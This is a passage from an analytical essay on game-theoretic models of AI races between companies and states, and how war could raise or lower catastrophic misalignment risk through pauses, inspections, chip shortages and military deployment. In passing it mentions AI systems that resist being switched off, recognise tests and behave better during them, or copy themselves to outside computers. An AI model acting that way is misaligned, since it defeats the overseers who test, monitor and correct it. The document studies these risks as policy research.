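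Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. An article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) reports that in their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. Near a level race, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if Π is more than N(N − 2) times B, and by speeding up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline ratio of Π to B, so slight restraint gets no response. With two labs the threshold is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down a little. Restraint by one of two hostile states might therefore get a better response than restraint by one of several companies, if the rival could see it.

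### More labs, or the same resources split further

Both models imply that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide an industry's fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute. The value of a month at which a lab stops slowing down rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. A new rival is another competitor to take the prize from, and each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard. For these figures, Gan assumes that four labs at a given speed are together no more dangerous than three. If each programme instead carries its own fixed hazard, labs may respond to a newcomer by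 slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect advanced AI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical size, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. If the same held for states, a large wartime budget might be less dangerous split between two national projects than spread over many companies.

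### What conflict would move

The labs in Gan's model are domestic companies competing for a commercial prize, so applying it to hostile states is an inference. Four of the model's terms seem likely to change in that case.

The prize share, π, is the easiest to connect with the earlier models. A winner ends up with Π + B and a loser with B, so enmity in the earlier sense is Π/(Π + B), or 0.75 in the baseline. With everything else fixed, the risk for three competitors is:

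| Enmity | Prize share, π | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 81% |

Risk rises steeply with enmity at first, then levels off once research reaches its cap. Conflict would raise enmity if losing the race came to mean subordination, as it can in Roussel and colleagues' model of states.

Decisiveness, κ, would rise if a lead of a few months could decide wars as well as markets. Because κ enters the condition only through the product κπ, doubling it has the same effect as doubling the prize share, π, though κ has no upper limit and π can't exceed 1.

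Conflict could raise or lower the number of separate programmes, N. If war merged three labs into two national projects and changed nothing else, the risk would fall from 75 to 53 percent. But if enmity between the two projects also rose from 0.75 to 1, the condition would be V = 8.0 percent and the risk would return to just under 75 percent. A rise of about 70 percent in decisiveness would have the same effect. Conflict could also add a programme by breaking an alliance, if a country that had relied on its ally's AI decided to build its own.

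Losing a common rule would have the largest effect. Going from the rule to a three-way race multiplies cumulative hazard by 23, far more than any change in enmity above 0.5. However, conflict can have this effect only if a common rule would otherwise have existed. No such rule binds AI companies today, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

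War could also make governments impatient. A government that saw a 5 percent chance each month of losing the war before its AI was ready would discount the future at roughly 5 percent a month. With the discount rate r at 5 percent, even if both sides obeyed a common rule, they would put 11 percent of compute into research and accept a 53 percent chance of catastrophe.

The labs in Gan's model also can't react to one another during the race, since each fixes its research share at the start. States, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, watch each other and adjust.

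### Restraint between countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause when one is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries, which supply 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version, the follower's own research closes an amount a of the gap each month and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, so the follower closes a gap of G in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time follow the AI Futures Project's estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

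In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A joint 12-month pause that continues safety research lowers it to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These results assume that both countries stop being dangerous once either reaches the end of the takeoff period. If each remains dangerous until its own programme finishes, the probability is 99 percent if they race, and a 24-month pause lowers it only to 79 percent, mainly because the follower does less safety research.

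A pause holds only if neither country expects to gain by cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from secretly resuming research if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival detects the cheating in time, the cheating country gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

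Inspectors who make m discoveries a month on average catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Inspections lower each country's payoff by 27 × m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

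The window shrinks because both countries keep adding compute during the pause. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, even though neither country has visibly changed its behavior. Halving the cost of inspection moves that point to month 31.8, while a two-month delay in responding to discovered cheating moves it to month 10.9. If the cost of inspection doubles, the agreement isn't worth it even at the start.

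Hostility could easily raise inspection costs, since few governments want a rival's inspectors in their data centres. It could also make winning more valuable. Gan values strategic control four times as much as survival without it. The formulas imply that the agreement would end at about month 12 if that ratio rose to six, and at about month 11 if it rose to eight. Above eight, the effect slowly reverses, because countries with more at stake also gain more from a pause and will give up more to protect it.

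A leader has less time before a closely matched follower catches up. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is then possible unless inspection becomes cheaper. Stafford and colleagues found that letting a laggard catch up can stop it from gambling, but in this model it makes a pause harder to keep. A leader that slows down alone can also increase the global risk. Gan's monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 percent when there is no follower, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when a follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up then.

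The dates are less reliable than their decimal places make them look, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and the game assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the same model, if the leader noticed nothing and restarted on schedule after a 36-month pause, it would still finish first, at month 39.6. The timing therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it in a war.

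The example also uses a much lower risk from racing than the 80 percent in the rest of the paper. When Gan uses the higher figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of joint safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.4.

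## Models that disagree on whether shared danger restrains rivals

In Gan's last example, a country that catches its rival cheating keeps waiting, because joining the race would probably kill everyone. If fear generally worked this way, even enemies would hold back once the danger was great enough, which would limit the harm a conflict could do. Formal models disagree on whether fear has this effect.

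*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that a great power should be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking, but sets out the logic of that view as a game. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. As with the hostile developers who chose between careful and fast, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

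Only the order of those numbers matters to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, but the game is useful for seeing what danger does. Suppose that each state that races adds an expected harm of x, which falls on both:

| One state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −x |
| Race | 4 − x | 2 − 2x |

If x is below 1, racing is still always better. If x is above 2, holding back is always better. In between, each state does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than 2 − x. That means more than 50 percent at x = 1.5 but only more than 10 percent at x = 1.9, so greater danger can make up for a lack of trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, places a race to superintelligence in this middle range and calls it a trust dilemma.

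Now suppose the total harm is x, however many states race. Against a rival that is racing, a state gets 2 − x by racing and −x by holding back. Racing is better by 2 whether x is 1 or 1,000, because holding back no longer prevents any of the harm.

### When holding back prevents nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on that second case. Two states can each deploy AGI, which is aligned with probability π. An aligned AGI is worth V in total, of which a share S goes to the state that did not deploy it. A misaligned one costs each state D, and deploying costs I. The state that deploys first (the leader) and the other (the follower) expect:

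leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

But deploying is worth more than nothing only when V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, because a state in it deploys even though it expects a net loss. Suppose that V is 100, π is 0.8, D is 500, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing. The leader expects −30 and the follower −100. If D doubles, they expect −130 and −200, so leading is still better by 70. The first threshold stays at 12.5 while the second rises from 137.5 to 262.5, so the greater danger widens the suicide region but does not delay deployment.

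The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys straight away and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In a comparison with nuclear deterrence, Tan instead assumes that a state that waits survives unharmed. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which equals the second AGI threshold when S is zero. So the contrast between AGI and nuclear weapons comes entirely from the assumption about waiting. If both states in the example could count on each other to wait, each would get 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

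In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the other model describes a race already under way. The argument has some merit. If both states expect that one of them will eventually deploy, each wants to do so just before the other, and the expected date can move earlier until deploying first is no better than deploying second. Preventing this requires something like an agreement that both sides trust.

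In this model, conflict affects S, the loser's share, rather than D. If hostility cuts S from 0.25 to 0, the threshold for deploying falls from 25 to 12.5. If the value of AGI were doubling every year, deployment would come a year earlier, leaving one less year for safety research. But S can't fall below zero, so the effect of hostility has a limit even in this model.

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally likely to build aligned AGI. If a state thinks its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D, or 50 in the example. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with D, so a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's would hurry more if it thought the danger was greater. The same formula implies that a government that trusts its rival's engineers more than its own would have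 a reason to wait.

Tan proposes to close the suicide region by having the winner share the prize, or by requiring states to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize, or the deposit would have to reach 1,000, twice one state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit as large as the damage from a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize, like Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, depends on trusting the winner, so it looks more feasible between allies than between enemies.

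### A payoff without a catastrophe in it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also conclude that rival states will neglect safety. Their paper is mainly about the cost of checking work done by AI, but a short passage on geopolitics gives each state the payoff

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψ × mⱼ,

where mᵢ is its own capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is a rivalry coefficient that measures how much the rival's capability hurts. Alignment work slows the growth of capability. A state that does more of it therefore lowers its own payoff and gets nothing in return, so both states do the minimum.

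This payoff does not get worse if AI escapes human control, so no amount of that danger could change the result. Catalini and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Some governments may think that way, but Catalini and colleagues assume it in building the model.

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, has no effect on how much safety a state chooses, because an extra unit of the state's own capability is worth 1 to it whatever ψ is. But ψ does affect the value of an agreement. If both states give up one unit of capability, each one's payoff changes by ψ − 1, so they both gain only if ψ is above 1. On this payoff alone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under that same condition. A more bitter rivalry therefore makes arms control more valuable but does not change how much a state gains by cheating.

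States again have a reason for restraint when their payoffs include the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose that dropping a safety measure gains a state 10 units of capability, each worth 1, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do it harm of size C. The state benefits from dropping the measure only if C is below 1,000. A war that doubled ψ would not change that limit, but a war that doubled the value of the state's own capability would raise it to 2,000.

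### Danger high enough to slow a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on what the competitors do. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

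The conditions for restraint are easiest to derive if the hazard is a constant, λ, whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and zero otherwise. If two level firms both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β but they face the hazard λ. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at only g(α − β), without danger. Keeping pace is at least as good for both when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

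Below this cutoff, two firms that start level won't keep pace for ever, because either would do better by racing. Now consider a leader whose rival will never slow down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and escapes the hazard until its rival catches up. It therefore prefers to race when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Between the two cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, the threat to race no matter what is no longer credible, because a leader would gain by slowing down alone.

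In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g, the speed of safety research, is 0.5. If time is in years, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1 a year, which mean a 39 and a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. The cutoffs are that high because AI is so lucrative in this example that a year of racing multiplies both firms' profits by 2.7. If safety research moved at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the firms would gain less by outrunning it, so the cutoffs would fall to about 10 and 18 percent.

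Hostility could move these cutoffs in either direction. If a rival's progress becomes more harmful, so that β rises from 1 to 1.5, the first cutoff halves to 0.25. Restraint then becomes possible at lower levels of danger because, as with ψ, both sides gain more from a joint slowdown. If a state's own progress becomes more valuable, so that α rises from 2 to 2.5, the cutoffs rise to 0.75 and 1.25. A war would probably raise both α and β, and the first cutoff depends only on the difference between them.

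These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If new systems instead stay hidden until their release, a firm that cheats builds up a lead before anyone notices, and keeps that lead in the race that follows. With the same values and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest delay before release that still allows mutual restraint:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
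|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

Rivals can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because the race that would follow cheating is then worse for the cheater too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay in detecting cheating by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal work, such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

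A competitor must also believe that its rival is willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can stop for good but can't slow down, and each fears that the other may never stop. In the paper's main example, the hazard rate of catastrophe is 1 a year while any firm keeps developing. If a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop together at once or race to catastrophe. Above 17 percent, a willing firm would stop first, and the chance that two willing firms race forever shrinks quickly as their trust in each other grows.

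Those thresholds are low because racing forever is certain to end in disaster, but a war could easily push trust below them. If war cut each government's estimate of the chance that the other would stop from 20 to 5 percent, both would race until catastrophe, even if both wanted to stop.

Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. When trust is about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes 2.5 years to arrive, but not if it takes one year. With faster news, each firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Better monitoring helps again only when the average delay falls below about seven months, which is short enough for one firm to stop first and wait for the other to follow.

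### When a moratorium pays

Roussel and colleagues also work out how bad a catastrophe must be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. As before, W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of a catastrophe, with a safe victory worth 1. A state that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability s. Let Q be the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

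C ≥ W × Q × (1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

It should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ s × W × Q × (e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Both conditions balance the lost chance of winning against the danger avoided. A pause avoids danger here even if the rival races, because the state that paused sometimes still wins, and does so safely.

Suppose that s is 0.85, σ is 0.2 and the winner takes everything (W = 1). The table gives the cost of catastrophe at which each state should pause, first for two level states and then for a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning:

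| Position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Ahead | Any cost | 0.70 |
| Behind | 1.57 | 3.63 |

If C is 1, states that are level can keep a mutual pause. If one is ahead, it pauses whatever the other does, and the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The state that is behind also gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model, but there the leader rushes too instead of pausing.

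In this model, making a catastrophe worse always favours a pause, but making it more likely can discourage a state from pausing alone. If the chance of catastrophe from racing doubles from 15 to 30 percent, the severity needed to sustain a mutual pause between evenly matched states falls from 0.76 to 0.29, but the severity needed for one state to pause alone rises from 2.16 to 3.06. In the model, taking a bigger risk also makes a state faster, so a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose the race. Greater danger therefore helps states keep an existing agreement but gives them less reason to start one by pausing first.

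### Whether leaders believe in the danger

In all the models that allow restraint, it depends on the danger that governments perceive. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of catastrophe, and takes this as support for the cancellation effect. But governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way, so the acceleration doesn't show which explanation is correct.

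Roussel and colleagues reply that belief in the danger is growing. They cite two pieces of evidence from 2023: a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. This is modest evidence about governments, because signing the declaration required very little of them, and a voter who agrees that AI is risky may still prefer a leader who promises to win the AI race.

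War would probably make governments less restrained by their belief that AI is dangerous, even if they still held that belief. A government that fears defeat this year thinks less about a catastrophe that might come in five years, and Catalini and colleagues build this attitude into their payoff. Wartime propaganda would also make the enemy look reckless, and under Tan's saviour premium, believing in the danger then becomes a reason to hurry.

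### Whether rivals can see each other

Fudenberg and Koh's case for restraint depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this is much harder for AGI than for nuclear weapons because AGI development takes place inside commercial cloud computing. It also argues that geopolitical mistrust blocks credible verification. Tan is more hopeful about the early stages of a race, because a leader that can confirm its rival is years from deployment has no need to rush. Near the end, knowing a rival's progress could instead speed up the race, since a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system first.

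A war would end most inspections and lengthen the delay before each side learned what the other was building. In the example above, lengthening the delay from two months to six would make mutual restraint impossible at a hazard of 0.75 a year, but not at 0.9. Governments at war also spy harder, which could shorten the delay. But a state is deterred from cheating only if it expects to be caught, and spies try to hide how much they can see.

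### How much winning is worth

Tan assumes that the second state to reach AGI loses everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such complete domination. If it didn't, the losers could catch up in time, and the winner might be unable to dominate all of them together. They also present the usual counterargument, that AI might speed up AI research so much that a small lead would quickly become overwhelming.

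In Roussel and colleagues' model, this dispute matters as much as the one about catastrophe. With the values used above, a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable if W is 0.56 or less, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be. So if two governments expected the loser to keep nearly half the value of a victory, they would not need to fear AI more than defeat for a pause to hold.

Winning may also be less likely than supporters of racing suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time to make AI safe, and that a state which expects AGI to give its rival total domination has a reason to go to war before the rival gets it. A government might give itself a 60 percent chance of finishing first, a 70 percent chance that its AGI will then be aligned and an 80 percent chance that nobody attacks it beforehand. If these are independent, its chance of all three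 is 34 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating for similar reasons. Rivals have more reason to prevent a victory by force when it would bring a greater advantage.

This argument is strongest when a government is deciding whether to start a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's. That view is reasonable for rivals in peacetime but much less reassuring once a war has begun and each government is looking for any advantage.

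War would also change how defeat compares with catastrophe. Suppose two evenly matched states have a stable pause with W at 0.5. If war convinces both that the loser will get nothing, W rises to 1, and the pause survives only if each thinks a catastrophe would be worse than defeat by at least 76 percent of the value of victory. If they come to see defeat as no better than extinction, C falls to zero and both race. More hostility can't increase the danger after that, because racing is already the most dangerous option either state has in this model.

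## Ways conflict changes misalignment risk without a race

Even if two powers are already racing as fast as they can, a war could make AI more dangerous. It could change where people use AI systems, how much power they give them and how soon anyone notices a failure. None of these changes requires a developer to cut safety work to beat a rival.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) give the fullest account of how conflict can change misalignment risk without a race. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, they study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't set great powers directly against each other, and ask whether these contribute much less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does. One of the dangers they examine is loss of control, where AI systems pursue objectives that their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override.

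### How a smaller war could lead to loss of control

Pressure to deploy is the pathway that most resembles the race channel. A government short of time and soldiers may use an AI system for command, logistics or intelligence before anyone has aligned it well. This depends on the same trade-off between safety and performance as the race models, and on leaders fearing defeat more than they fear the system.

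Kempkey and colleagues see several ways this pathway could fail. Aligning a system may reduce its performance only slightly, and commanders may become more wary of unpredictable systems when a mistake could lose the war. They are also unsure whether conflict adds any pressure beyond that of ordinary competition in AI. Miles Brundage gives reason to take this doubt seriously in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that commercial rivalry alone already leads AI companies to cut corners.

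Conflict can also raise misalignment risk by leading people to give AI systems more powers. A long war drains ministries and armies of staff, and AI may take over their jobs. A misaligned system becomes more dangerous if it can read military communications, issue commands or act without human approval. The risk can rise in this way even if the enemy has no AI and the system is no more misaligned than it would have been in peacetime. The argument is strongest for fragile states. But if AI supports officials instead of replacing them, it might strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption.

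Strong states at war also use AI to do more with the same staff. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports an American intelligence official's figures for Maven, a system that helps the US military find and process targets. Image recognition raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Maven assists people rather than replacing them, but if the same staff had to check fifty times as many targets, they would have a fiftieth of the time for each.

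War also makes AI failures harder to see and stop. Outside monitors may get little reliable information from a war zone. If something goes wrong, they may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused it, and there may be nobody with the authority or safe access to shut the system down. Wars also bring together many AI systems built by different people, and their interactions can cause failures even if none of the systems is misaligned. Haste plays some part too, because leaders who expect an early advantage to be decisive may rush to build AI into systems that are hard to change later.

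Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes two military practices that could make this worse. Some units adopt AI tools without official approval, and some systems are updated in the middle of a campaign, so headquarters may not know which AI systems its forces are using. But satellite images and public data are making war zones easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that divided control may be the larger problem, because it makes intervening impractical even when the failure is visible.

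All three pathways assume that smaller states and armed groups will get AI capable enough to escape control. They might get it through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but Kempkey and colleagues don't forecast when that will happen.

They also decline to put numbers on this part of their study, saying that numbers would give false precision. For great-power war and terrorism, they split the risk into factors and rate how likely conflict is to raise each one, but they judge the evidence on loss of control too thin even for that. They call this link a priority for further work rather than a settled finding. That seems right, since each step is plausible but nobody has yet measured any of them.

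### When the same system behaves worse

War could also expose existing faults in AI systems. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that misalignment may be more likely to surface in conflict because conditions are unfamiliar and change quickly, and because enemies try to deceive and disrupt the systems.

The paper illustrates the problem with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. Tests that resembled the training would never have revealed the fault. A military system that learned its goals in peacetime exercises could have a similar fault.

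Models for military work may also be harder to align. Developers usually train their models to be honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive enemies and help to use force, but only with authorization. CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether military settings make models misbehave more. If they do, the risk of misalignment would rise in wartime even if developers did the same safety work as in peacetime.

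### A model of great-power war that leaves out racing

In 2022 Stephen Clare, who had researched great-power conflict for the charity Founders Pledge, built a numerical model of how such conflict could lead to an existential catastrophe. Clare distinguished international tension, war, and war combined with another risk, such as a second disaster striking a weakened civilization. The model gives a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war before 2100, consistent with Ord's guess that such war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk.

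More than 99 percent of that risk comes from new military technologies, a category that includes AI but is much broader. Clare thought it more likely than not that such technologies would appear, and gave these ranges for what would happen next:

| | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that states deploy the technologies | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Chance that deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

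At the midpoints of these ranges, war raises the chance of catastrophe from 1.3 percent to 6.4 percent if the technologies exist. War makes deployment 2.9 times as likely and each deployment 1.7 times as dangerous, so most of the increase comes from using weapons that would have stayed in storage in peacetime.

The 1 to 2 percent figure excludes peacetime racing, so it doesn't show that racing matters less than deployment. Clare classes racing under tension, which could speed up dangerous technology and make cooperation harder, but left tension out of the numerical model because its effects were too uncertain. Several of the academics Clare consulted also objected that the model lacks feedback, such as new weapons making tension worse.

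Clare wasn't sure that tension raises the risk overall, because frightened states also develop defenses. For AI, computer security is a plausible example. A laboratory that protects its models against foreign spies also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers, a failure that CNAS warns may be impossible to reverse. Clare added that a divided world might also be safer because countries with different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake.

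### If a war cuts off the supply of chips

A war could lower misalignment risk most directly by slowing AI development. Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, and even chips made in the United States go there for packaging, the last stage of production. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over the island would almost certainly slow AI progress. It cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and a much more pessimistic forecast in which world chip production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

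Most wars would not have this effect. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in February 2026 disrupted the supply of a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip factories need. Iran also struck Amazon and Oracle data centers in the Gulf. Even so, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) predicted little effect on the growth of computing power unless the war escalated dramatically. Chipmakers are profitable enough to outbid other buyers, and TSMC spends less than 3 percent of its revenue on electricity. Epoch AI also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers.

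Even a war that did stop chip production would lower the risk only if safety research continued during the delay. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so a 20-month delay would lower it by less than two points. The reduction would be smaller if the shortage also slowed safety research, which needs computing power too. AI systems already in use would keep running on existing chips, so the shortage would reduce only the danger from new advances.

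The shortage would also have to leave one rival clearly ahead, since close races were the most dangerous in several of the models. It isn't clear which side would lose more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign factories for advanced chips, which suggests that China is preparing to manage without Taiwan. The piece also says that new American plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its lead, because China still depends on foreign chips and a war would cut it off from them.

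### If armed forces insist on reliable systems

Soldiers have good reason to distrust a weapon that might not work. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, finds that fully autonomous drones are not yet widely used because human pilots still outperform them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even as autonomous technology became easier to get. In peacetime, testing can also take years. The US Navy ordered Northrop Grumman's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew about a year later, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019.

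War weakens this caution. Ukraine has cut testing and approval for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, they simply stop using it. This makes sense for a cheap drone whose failures are obvious, but not for an AI system that could resist being switched off. Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers to military AI, though not the technical and industrial ones. An article in Lawfare argues that even small advantages matter in war, and that fast-tracked or classified purchasing makes it easier to hurry.

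Governments can also lower their standards without a major war. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Cautious military testing would lower the risk of misalignment only if the tests could detect wrong goals as well as poor performance. Wrong goals are difficult to detect, partly because a system that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Even if tests missed them, caution would still help if it kept people in charge of important decisions, since a hidden fault does less harm in a system with little power.

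### If governments merge competing projects

In the race models, merging a country's laboratories into one wartime project can lower the risk, as long as enmity between the remaining competitors doesn't rise too much. But these race models leave out what a country loses by relying on one project. CNAS warns that if a single family of AI models dominates national security work, a fault in it could affect everything at once. It advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and a sound model always catches the fault in a faulty one. Two independent models would then both be faulty 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for two copies of the same model.

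The merged project would also have to use its freedom from domestic competition to be more careful. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* instead predicts secret state projects that leave little room for safety research, although it adds that rivals might sabotage each other enough to delay advanced AI significantly.

Rivalry might instead push governments towards common standards. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The standards might reduce the suspicion that drives a race, but they would directly lower the risk of misalignment only if they also covered safety, because a system that is clearly military can still have the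 wrong goals.

### Telling the causes apart

These effects can occur together, so a rise in the hazard during a war would not by itself show that racing caused it. In an invented example, developers and armies deploy two misaligned systems each month in peacetime. Each has a 1 percent chance of holding enough power to cause a catastrophe and, if it does, a 5 percent chance of not being stopped in time. The hazard is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent a month.

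If war raises the last two numbers by half, to 1.5 and 7.5 percent, the hazard rises to 0.225 percent without any racing. If haste instead raises the number of misaligned systems from 2 to 4.5 and changes nothing else, the hazard is also 0.225 percent. A shared rule that slowed developers down would address the second cause but not the first. Other effects of conflict could also hide the harm from racing. If racing doubled the danger of each new system while a chip shortage halved the number of new systems, the hazard from new systems would stay the same.

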